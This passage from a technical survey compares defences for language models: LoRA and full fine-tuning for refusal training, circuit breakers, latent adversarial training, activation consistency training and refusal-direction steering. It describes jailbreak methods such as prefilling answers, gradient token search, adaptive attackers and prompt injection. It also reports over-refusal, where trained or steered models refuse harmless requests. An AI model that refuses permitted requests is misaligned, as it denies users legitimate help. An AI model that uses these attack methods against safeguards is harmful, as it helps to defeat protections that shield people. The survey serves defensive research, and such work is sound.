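Full fine-tuning on safety data alone blocked almost every jailbreak but reduced the models' capabilities the most. On Qwen, it cut successful attacks from 40.1% to 0.05%, and the maths score fell by almost 11 points. With LoRA, 7.8% of attacks succeeded and the maths score fell by one point. Adding general data to full fine-tuning did not improve this trade-off on Qwen, where 16.3% of attacks succeeded and the maths score recovered by only one point. On Mistral, the mixed data preserved the maths score, but attacks succeeded about four times as often as with LoRA.

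Some of the damage from full fine-tuning was probably over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Refusals scored zero because an answer counted as correct only if it began with the right letter. On a programming test, the same model fell only from 68.6% to 66.3%. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. LoRA left Llama's MMLU score at 53.5%, so it did not make the model refuse ordinary exam questions. However, exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, and Mou and colleagues report no over-refusal rate for prompts that do.

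LoRA compares less well with full fine-tuning when both use DPO. Full fine-tuning on safety data blocked more attacks than LoRA on every model, and Llama's maths score was unchanged, though its MMLU score again collapsed. With mixed data, DPO made Llama slightly more vulnerable than the original model. Mou and colleagues found that DPO changed the weights much less than supervised refusal training, which fits its smaller effect on both attacks and abilities.

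The results were similar on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B. Refusal training with LoRA reduced successful attacks from 29.6% to 6.1% and the maths score from 74.8 to 71.0. Full fine-tuning on safety data reduced them to 0.1% and 59.4. The larger model needed a LoRA rank of 16 for the best results, while the main experiments used 8. Rank had only a slight effect overall. Very high ranks weakened the safety gain a little, and very low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more than other ranks did.

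These tests show some generalisation, because SafeEdit's training examples cover only 15 of the 48 kinds of attack in the full dataset, and WildJailbreak comes from a different source. The variety of the training data still mattered. When Mou and colleagues trained Qwen in three rounds, each on five of the 15 kinds, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%. The final rate is almost twice the rate they got by training on all 15 kinds at once. They used no adaptive attacks and name them as a problem for future work.

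The comparison also depends on the training recipe. LoRA's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times that of full fine-tuning. The two methods need different rates, but Mou and colleagues report results for only one rate each, measured at the end of training. A shorter run of full fine-tuning might have come closer to LoRA, blocking fewer attacks and doing less damage. They also did not train LoRA on the mixed data.

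### Does LoRA keep safety separate?

Mou and colleagues found that in most layers, the LoRA update was larger in total size than the update from full fine-tuning. To explain how LoRA preserves a model's abilities, they argue that the direction of the update matters more than its size.

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a set of input directions, the strength of its response to each, and the output that each produces. Let $V_0$ hold the main input directions of the original matrix $W_0$, one per column, and $V_\Delta$ those of the update $\Delta W$. Mou and colleagues computed

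$$S = V_\Delta^{\top} V_0$$

whose entries are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. If all the entries are near zero, the sets are nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Suppose now that an input consists of a part $x_0$ along the model's directions and a part $x_\Delta$ along the update's. The new matrix turns it into

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)(x_0 + x_\Delta) = W_0x_0 + \Delta W x_\Delta + \underbrace{W_0x_\Delta + \Delta W x_0}_{\text{interference}}$$

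and the interference vanishes if the two sets are orthogonal and contain every direction to which their matrices respond. Using the eight strongest directions of each matrix, Mou and colleagues found that the largest cosine was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The low figure for LoRA is weaker evidence than it seems, because LoRA's directions are about as unrelated to the model's as random ones would be. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the largest of many such cosines would be several times that. Full fine-tuning's strong overlap with the model's directions is more surprising. The calculation also covers only eight directions, a small part of what a large weight matrix responds to, so it doesn't rule out interference with the rest.

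LoRA also does better on a more direct measurement. Mou and colleagues ran harmless requests and jailbreaks through the models before and after refusal training, and measured how far the activations moved. LoRA moved them less than full fine-tuning on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. LoRA does not always produce this separation. When they trained adapters on 4,000 examples of finance or programming, the updates overlapped more with the model's main directions and harmed its general abilities more.

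LoRA can damage a model by adding new directions to its weight matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors (the main directions) of models' weight matrices before and after training on tasks such as programming and maths. LoRA added strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, while full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing ones. Scaling down the new directions restored much of what the models had forgotten, with little loss of the new skill.

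LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in those experiments, but with some learning rates and scaling constants it forgot more, even when both methods had learned the new task equally well. The fact that LoRA's new directions are orthogonal to the original ones therefore can't by itself explain why refusal training with LoRA does so little damage. Harmless requests would also have to activate the new directions only weakly, as the activation measurements suggest.

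### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems but can also weaken their refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on or off by the user. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The weights were the same in both modes, so the difference came from the reasoning.

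Developers therefore often repeat safety training after training a model to reason, and this can undo some of the improvement in reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop

$$J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)$$

where $J$ is the model's score on reasoning tests, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

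Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could train models to refuse harmful requests without weakening their reasoning. They used three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, using full fine-tuning for 5 passes through the data or LoRA for 10. After every pass, they measured refusals on StrongREJECT and scores on tests of maths, science and programming, which makes it less likely that an unlucky stopping point decided the result.

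Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA reached similar safety and kept reasoning close to its original level on all three models. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model a little on maths. Some other scores rose slightly.

The LoRA could also be very small. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME, a maths competition, and came close to the best on a science test. Xue and Mirzasoleiman then placed the LoRA in different parts of the model. Each transformer layer contains a block that expands the activation and later shrinks it. Adapting only the matrix that expands it, called the up-projection, worked as well as adapting the whole block, and better on programming. Adapting this matrix only in the 17th to 32nd of the 48 layers worked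 nearly as well as adapting it in all of them, while choosing earlier or later layers gave worse results. Researchers have also found the clearest refusal directions in the middle layers, which fits the idea that the LoRA works on the same part of the computation.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the results with a simplified mathematical model in which each task is a linear function. The original task and the new one depend on orthogonal sets of input directions, but the new task's data contains a little noise in the original task's directions. Full fine-tuning learns to ignore that noise by setting the corresponding weights to zero, and so erases the original task. LoRA can change only $r$ directions. If the new task needs $r_{\text{new}}$ of them, LoRA uses any left over to suppress noise as well, and the error it causes on the original task is at most

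$$C\cdot\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{orig}}}$$

plus a term that shrinks to nothing as the noise does. Here $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero, and $d_{\text{orig}}$ is the stable rank of the original task. A skill spread over many directions therefore loses little when the rank is slightly too high. LoRA also has to have enough rank for the new task, or it can't learn it. On this account, LoRA works best for adding something simple, such as refusal, to something complex, such as reasoning.

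The mathematical model assumes much of what it is meant to show. It treats the two tasks as orthogonal, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues found safety and general ability closely entangled. It also assumes that full fine-tuning continues until the loss is as low as possible. Because the noise is faint, training would erase the original task far more slowly than it learned the new one, so a developer who stopped early would preserve much more of the original task.

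These experiments did not cover jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman say that defending against them usually requires measures beyond safety training, such as input filters. Their results show that a tiny adapter can restore refusals of plainly worded requests, but not how well it would withstand an attacker.

LoRA is only one way to reduce the safety tax. *ThinkSafe* (2026) changes the training data. It steers the model towards refusal, then trains it on the safe reasoning it writes. These examples are closer to the model's own way of reasoning than examples from a larger model would be. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes freezing the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training.

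### Conflicting results on chat models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation predicts that LoRA should do worse when the skill to preserve is simpler than reasoning. They tested this on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a small chat model not specially trained to reason, and LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Yet Mou and colleagues got good results from LoRA on four chat models that weren't reasoning models either.

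The two experiments measured different abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used three short tests of language understanding, such as choosing the more likely cause of an event. Mou and colleagues tested maths, programming, general knowledge and open-ended conversation. By Xue and Mirzasoleiman's account, maths and programming should be the easiest to preserve, so the choice of tests may explain part of the conflict. But conversation, which depends heavily on following instructions, was also largely preserved. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, LoRA lowered Qwen's score from 7.65 to 7.64 and Llama's from 7.43 to 7.31, while Mistral's fell further, from 6.55 to 6.20.

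The models and data also differed. Mou and colleagues used models about five to nine times larger, which may have had more capacity to learn a new behaviour. Their training requests were jailbreaks, which look quite unlike ordinary questions, and GPT-4 wrote the answers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety data paired harmful questions with direct refusals. A small model trained on such examples might more easily learn to refuse short questions in general.

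Model size and training data seem more likely explanations than a general failure of LoRA on chat models. Researchers could separate the effects of the two by training the small model on SafeEdit and the larger ones on direct refusals.

### How much depends on tuning

Other comparisons also find little difference in safety between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 11,500 safety examples. Their results for the two methods are close, although they describe LoRA as consistently worse. On test requests from the same source as the training data, 87.6%, 92.4% and 92.0% of answers were safe with LoRA, compared with 89.2%, 92.2% and 92.8% with full fine-tuning. Attacks found by an automated search for token strings succeeded more often against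 the LoRA version of all three models, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Full fine-tuning harmed general ability more, especially for Llama, which scored 0.339 on a set of general tests after full fine-tuning and 0.652 after LoRA.

Wang and colleagues' own method suggests that ordinary LoRA has a high enough rank to do better, but that its training does not find the better solution. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each meant to represent one concept. They picked the features that differed most between safe and unsafe answers and started $B$ from those directions instead of from zeros. With the same rank as their ordinary LoRA, the three models then gave 96.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% safe answers. All three results beat full fine-tuning, and the automated attack also succeeded less often.

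LoRA can match full fine-tuning with other kinds of safety training too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using its own training method, and found that their average attack success rates and accuracy differed by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Its LoRA adapters had a rank of 128 and about 5% as many parameters as the model, making them far larger than those Mou and colleagues used.

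An older experiment found almost no difference in robustness on a much simpler task. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative, then used each model's gradients to find synonyms that would mislead it. For one model, the attack succeeded 18.6% of the time after training with LoRA and 18.5% after training without it. The difference was also less than half a percentage point for two other models. Swapping words in a film review is very different from a jailbreak, but these attacks were at least tailored to each model.

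Small gaps like those in Wang and colleagues' results may come from the training settings. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, examined this with unusually careful controls. They trained small models, with 400 million parameters, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. A developer could use such a classifier to screen requests, though it doesn't answer them. They repeated most of the training runs 15 times from different random starting points. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags and the share of safe prompts that it lets through, so guessing scores 50%.

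At learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. Alderete and colleagues then searched for the best rate for each method on one of their two types of model. At those rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence. LoRA was also much more sensitive to a poorly chosen rate. At five times the original rate, its accuracy in the search fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning.

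The training target also mattered. On the other type of model, which generates text, Alderete and colleagues trained the classifier to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. LoRA's score rose by 4.0 points to 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning at 82.6%. The reason came after the verdict and so could not influence it in use, so the benefit came from training. Adding the same fixed sentence to every example did not help, while reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 60% of the benefit. The classifier therefore seems to have learned partly from the information in the reasons that was specific to each prompt. Some of the 4-point gain may reflect poor tuning, however, because halving the learning rate improved the version without reasons by 1.7 points.

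Neither training method worked well against unfamiliar jailbreaks. On prompts from WildJailbreak, the classifiers' balanced accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 69.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter model given only written instructions scored between 73% and 78%. The classifiers also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. Training on reasons reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

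These results look much worse than those of Mou and colleagues, whose LoRA models resisted most jailbreaks from the same collection. But Mou and colleagues trained specifically on jailbreaks and started with much larger chat models that could already refuse many of them, while Alderete and colleagues started with small models that could not recognise unsafe prompts at all. How well refusal training generalises may therefore depend more on the original model and the training examples than on whether the developer uses LoRA.

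## LoRA training that targets harmful internal representations

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for the text of its refusals. The model can still write a harmful answer if something stops the refusal from starting. An attacker can do this by prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's answer. In tests on Llama 3 8B, plainly worded harmful requests succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for requests with a prefilled opening.

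Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran those tests in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and proposed training the model's activations instead. An attacker can word a harmful request in many ways, but the model presumably passes through similar internal states whenever it writes the same kind of harmful answer. Training that disrupts those states should therefore make the answer fail however the attacker phrased the request.

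### How circuit breakers work

The method needs two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a model that had no safety restrictions. They removed examples that closely resembled those in HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, such as ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest.

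A model that already refuses harmful requests needs extra training data. When Llama 3 reads such a request, its activations may reflect the coming refusal more than the harmful answer. The training data therefore included some harmful answers without the requests that led to them, and the retain set included refusals so that training would preserve them. Adding examples that got past the refusals lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

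During training, the software runs each example through the original model and through a copy with a LoRA. Let $h_0$ be an activation in the original and $h$ the same activation in the copy. At step $t$ of $T$, the loss for a harmful example $x_s$ and a retained example $x_r$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = c\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h_0(x_s))\big) + c\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert$$

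where $c$ is a constant. An untrained LoRA changes nothing, so at first the two harmful activations point the same way and their cosine is 1. Training turns the copy's activation away until it is at right angles to the original. The harmful term is then zero and stops pushing. The other term measures how far the retained activations have moved, and training keeps that distance small.

At the start of training, nearly all the weight is on the term that disrupts harmful activations. By the end, the two terms have equal weight. The low early weight on retained examples does limited damage, because the LoRA has not yet moved their activations far.

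Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20, on both the request and answer tokens. They put LoRA on every weight matrix in layers 0 to 20. Later layers cannot affect the activations at layer 20, so a LoRA there would have learned nothing from this loss. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The loss does not specify what the model should write in place of a harmful answer. The model often begins to comply, then switches to meaningless text before giving any useful information. With some prefilled openings, the activations changed sharply before the model generated any text.

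### The original single-turn results

The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench for two chat models. R2D2, an adversarial training method from the HarmBench paper, repeatedly searches for token strings that make the model comply and trains the model to refuse them. The average covers ten tests, including three that the table omits.

| Test | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: R2D2 | Mistral 7B: circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B: original | Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers |
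|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Gradient search for token strings | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilled answers | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
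| Steering towards harmful answers | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2, which was trained against the gradient search, resisted that attack slightly better than circuit breakers did, but it did much worse against prefilling and rewriting. Circuit breakers, which were not trained on any attacks, also held up fairly well when the attacker could choose the input vectors or steer the activations. Those attacks require far more access to the model than sending messages does.

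General ability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell slightly, while the average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4% for Mistral and fell from 68.8% to 68.3% for Llama. R2D2 scored lower, but its earlier training was different, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

Over-refusal rose more noticeably. On 500 harmless requests from real conversations, the share that Llama refused or answered with gibberish went from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's went from 2.0% to 3.4%. Probably few of these requests resembled harmful ones. XSTest would have been a harder test, but its prompts were in the training data.

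The protection also depended on the kind of harm in the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the model best resisted requests in that category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected better against other kinds of harm than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Circuit breakers therefore need examples of the kinds of harm they are meant to block, though they may not need examples of every jailbreak.

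All of these tests used single messages and general-purpose attacks, and later adaptive and multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often.

Circuit breakers also needed different training settings on other models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) retrained them with a rank-16 LoRA and needed 500 steps instead of 150 to disrupt the harmful activations while preserving the rest. *HARC* (2026) used the same rank to retrain both circuit breakers and a later method called RepBend. RepBend trains the model to move harmful activations as far as possible from their original positions, so, unlike circuit breakers, it keeps pushing them after they are at right angles to the originals. It also pulls those activations towards refusal and penalises changes in the model's output probabilities.

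### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them, but finding text that works as an attack is slow because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually. Latent adversarial training instead attacks the model's activations, which are continuous and can be adjusted by following the gradient. During training, it finds a small change to the activations that makes the model fail, then trains the model to behave well despite that change.

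The aim is to protect against unfamiliar inputs, and the attacker need not have access to activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, reasoned that some failures are hard to trigger by searching through inputs but easier to trigger partway through the model. Their version looks for whatever perturbation most increases the loss:

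$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, $y$ is the desired output, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The method usually beat training on perturbed inputs in image and text tests, but Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. With some settings, training strengthened the trojans (hidden triggers) that the researchers had planted and hoped to remove.

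Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a specific goal. For each harmful request they had a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$. The inner step looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\Big[-\log p(y^-\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-p(y^+\mid h+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

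The outer step keeps $\delta^*$ in place and trains the weights with the two answers swapped, so the model learns to refuse despite the perturbation. The researchers perturbed four layers at once, only at the tokens of the request. They also trained on ordinary conversations without perturbations to preserve the model's usefulness.

It is unclear whether the jailbreak results apply to LoRA. Sheshadri and colleagues describe those runs as fine-tuning and do not specify which weights they trained. They report using LoRA, at rank 64, only in experiments on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget dangerous biology. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with LoRA alone and to 26.9% with perturbations added, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on two examples brought the scores back to 63.0%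 and 55.4%, so most of the knowledge was recoverable. Another unlearning method in the paper changed the original weights directly.

The jailbreak runs combined perturbed activations with perturbed input embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, attacks that prefilled the answer produced harmful text 48.8% of the time with the original model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbations. Refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable to requests rewritten by another model, raising their success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while refusal training with perturbations lowered it to 3.3%. Training with perturbations also reduced the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

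In tests on the older Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure. Their method needed nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. Counting passes overstates the practical difference because it ignores how many the hardware can run in parallel. R2D2 took about 36 times as many GPU hours as their method.

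Perturbing only the embeddings gave most of the advantage over R2D2. It took the same nine passes and lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks to 4.3% and rewriting attacks to 3.0%, compared with 7.3% and 6.5% for R2D2. Adding perturbations in later layers improved average robustness further. On Llama 3, perturbations aimed at producing harmful answers gave much more protection against prefilling and gradient search than those aimed only at preventing refusals.

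### Activation consistency training for reasoning models

Reasoning models are also harder to protect because their reasoning can lead them to comply with harmful requests. Supervising a safe answer therefore means supervising the hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens before it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) adapts activation consistency training (ACT), a 2025 method that trains on the model's activations before its reasoning begins.

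Each training pair consists of a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak version $x'$ that asks for the same thing. The wording differs, but the software puts the same few tokens after both: markers for the end of the user's message, the start of the answer and, in reasoning models, the start of the reasoning. There are usually about six of these shared tokens. ACT makes the activations there after $x'$ match those that the original model had after $x$:

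$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(x')_{\ell,t}-h_0(x)_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^2$$

The sums run over every layer $\ell$ and every shared token $t$, and $h_0$ comes from the frozen original. Unlike circuit breakers, this loss gives the harmful request's representation a specific target, which is the original model's representation of the plain version. It therefore depends on the original model refusing plain requests. ACT would do little for a model like the original Mistral 7B, which complied with 57.8% of them.

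For the jailbreak tests, Shah and colleagues trained LoRA only on matrices in the attention blocks, the parts of each layer that mix information between positions. On most models these were the query and value matrices. The rank was 64 on four of the five models and 8 on the smallest. They used about 100 jailbreak pairs per model and 100 harmless instructions whose activations were meant to stay the same.

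The study compared ACT with BCT, which trains on outputs. For each jailbreak, BCT trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request. Both methods used the same pairs and applied LoRA to the same matrices.

The static test used jailbreaks of held-out requests. In the adaptive test, the attacker was another language model, trained with reinforcement learning against each defended model in turn. It could read the target's answers and revise its messages, and it had up to 40 tries at each request.

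| Model | Static: no defence | Static: BCT | Static: ACT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15% | 0% |

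ACT did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and equally well on GPT-OSS. These are strong results for so little training data, but the attacker had practised on only 15 requests and had no access to gradients. ACT also reduced capability more, lowering MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. Shah and colleagues did not report how often the jailbreak-trained models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

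Another experiment tested whether refusal depended on the model's reasoning. The researchers replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT versions of most of the five models complied. The ACT version of Qwen3 8B refused all 82 requests even when it was also given the first sentence of a harmful answer. In ACT models, refusal therefore seems to be determined before the reasoning starts, as expected from where the loss is applied.

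ACT was less reliable against prompt injection, for which separate LoRAs were trained on pairs of the same task with and without an injection. Static injections succeeded at most 3.5% of the time on the two Qwen3 models and Gemma 4, but between 16.5% and 39.3% of the time on GPT-OSS and Phi-4. An adaptive attacker with eight tries succeeded in 37.0% of cases on GPT-OSS, 49.5% on Phi-4, 59.3% on Qwen3 8B, 63.0% on Qwen3 1.7B and over 96% on Gemma 4. BCT did worse on every model except Phi-4.

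The difference may arise because a jailbreak defence only has to trigger a refusal, which the model can already produce, while resisting a prompt injection requires the model to work out which instruction to follow.

Shah and colleagues found some evidence that ACT works through a simple trigger. For each layer, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original's at the shared tokens. Adding these directions to the original Qwen3 8B at high strength made it refuse every jailbreak, but also 20.7% of harmless prompts. Subtracting them from the ACT version cut its refusal rate on jailbreaks to 1.2%. The smaller Qwen3 behaved similarly but refused 56.1% of harmless prompts. On the other three models, the directions only partly reproduced the effect.

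### Whether the objective or the small update matters more

Zou and colleagues chose LoRA because they expected it to make training more stable and preserve more of the model's abilities. They don't report comparing it with full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results alone how much LoRA contributed. Other experiments hold either the objective or the trained parameters fixed.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used one objective with both kinds of training. Its method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it from the activations, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the new direction that the model relies on and repeats the process, removing all the directions found so far:

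$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. A jailbreak that suppresses one direction should leave others working. With full fine-tuning, the average success rate of six attacks fell to 1.6%, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. LoRA did about equally well, so this objective did not need a small update to work.

Changing the objective while keeping LoRA made a larger difference. When Zou and colleagues replaced their cosine loss on Llama 3 with one that pulled harmful activations towards random vectors, the average attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 9.7%. Two other losses failed to train properly. On Qwen3 1.7B, BCT did much worse than ACT even though its LoRA had eight times the rank, which also suggests that the objective matters. Some of that gap could come from tuning, since the two methods used different learning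 rates and batch sizes.

The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained show a similar pattern, though their training did not target internal states. In the models that generate text, adding reasons raised balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13.3 points with LoRA and 11.0 with full fine-tuning, while switching between the two methods changed it by at most two points. But in the other type of model, full fine-tuning scored 5.8 points higher than LoRA.

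A strong training objective can also lower attack success rates by making the model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Mistral 7B with R2D2 and another with ordinary instruction data, using the same LoRA budget. After 50 steps, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the R2D2 model and 50.5% of the time against the instruction-trained model. But the R2D2 model refused every safe prompt in XSTest and gave no useful answers to 60 harmless requests.

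By step 500, the model refused only 22.8% of the XSTest prompts, and static attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. When Lan and colleagues optimised the attacks again for that version of the model, the success rate was 61.3%.

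## Activation steering towards refusal

Circuit breakers and ACT change a model's activations through training, whereas activation steering changes them directly while the model runs, usually by adding the refusal direction. Much of the evidence about this direction comes from researchers trying to understand how models refuse rather than build a defence.

### Computing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed refusal directions for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the tokens that the software places between the user's instruction and the model's answer. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

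$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\ \text{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

This produced one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each type and kept the vector that was best at causing refusals when added and preventing refusals when removed, with little other effect on the model.

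They then added the chosen vector at the layer it came from, at every position in the text. The models refused harmless instructions they would normally have followed. When asked for three ways in which yoga benefits physical health, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that two harmful training requests gave $(2, 5)$ and $(4, 3)$ while two harmless ones gave $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The averages are $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the refusal direction is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. How far an activation $h$ points along $r$ is its score:

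$$s(h) = \frac{r\cdot h}{\lVert r\rVert} = \frac{3h_1 + 4h_2}{5}$$

Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score is above 3. It then refuses both harmful training requests, which score 5.2 and 4.8. The table shows what happens to three other requests when the developer adds $r$ at strengths of 0.5 and 1.

| Request | Activation | Score without steering | Score at strength 0.5 | Score at strength 1 |
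|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 (answered) | 3.5 (refused) | 6.0 (refused) |
| Harmless question with alarming words | (2, 1) | 2.0 (answered) | 4.5 (refused) | 7.0 (refused) |
| Ordinary harmless question | (1, −1) | −0.2 (answered) | 2.3 (answered) | 4.8 (refused) |

At strength 0.5 the steering blocks the jailbreak, but it also blocks the harmless question that was already near the boundary. At full strength, which Arditi and colleagues used, it blocks everything. The reason is that

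$$s(h + \alpha r) = s(h) + \alpha\lVert r\rVert$$

and the added term does not depend on the request. Every score rises by the same amount, so steering never changes their order. In this example, strength 0.5 has exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3 to 0.5. No strength blocks the jailbreak and spares the question with alarming words, while strengths between 0.2 and 0.4 block the question and miss the jailbreak.

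### The cost of steering every input

In a real model, the later layers can treat two shifted activations differently, so a fixed vector could in principle affect harmful requests more than harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found little sign of this. They computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and refusals to answer vague questions. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

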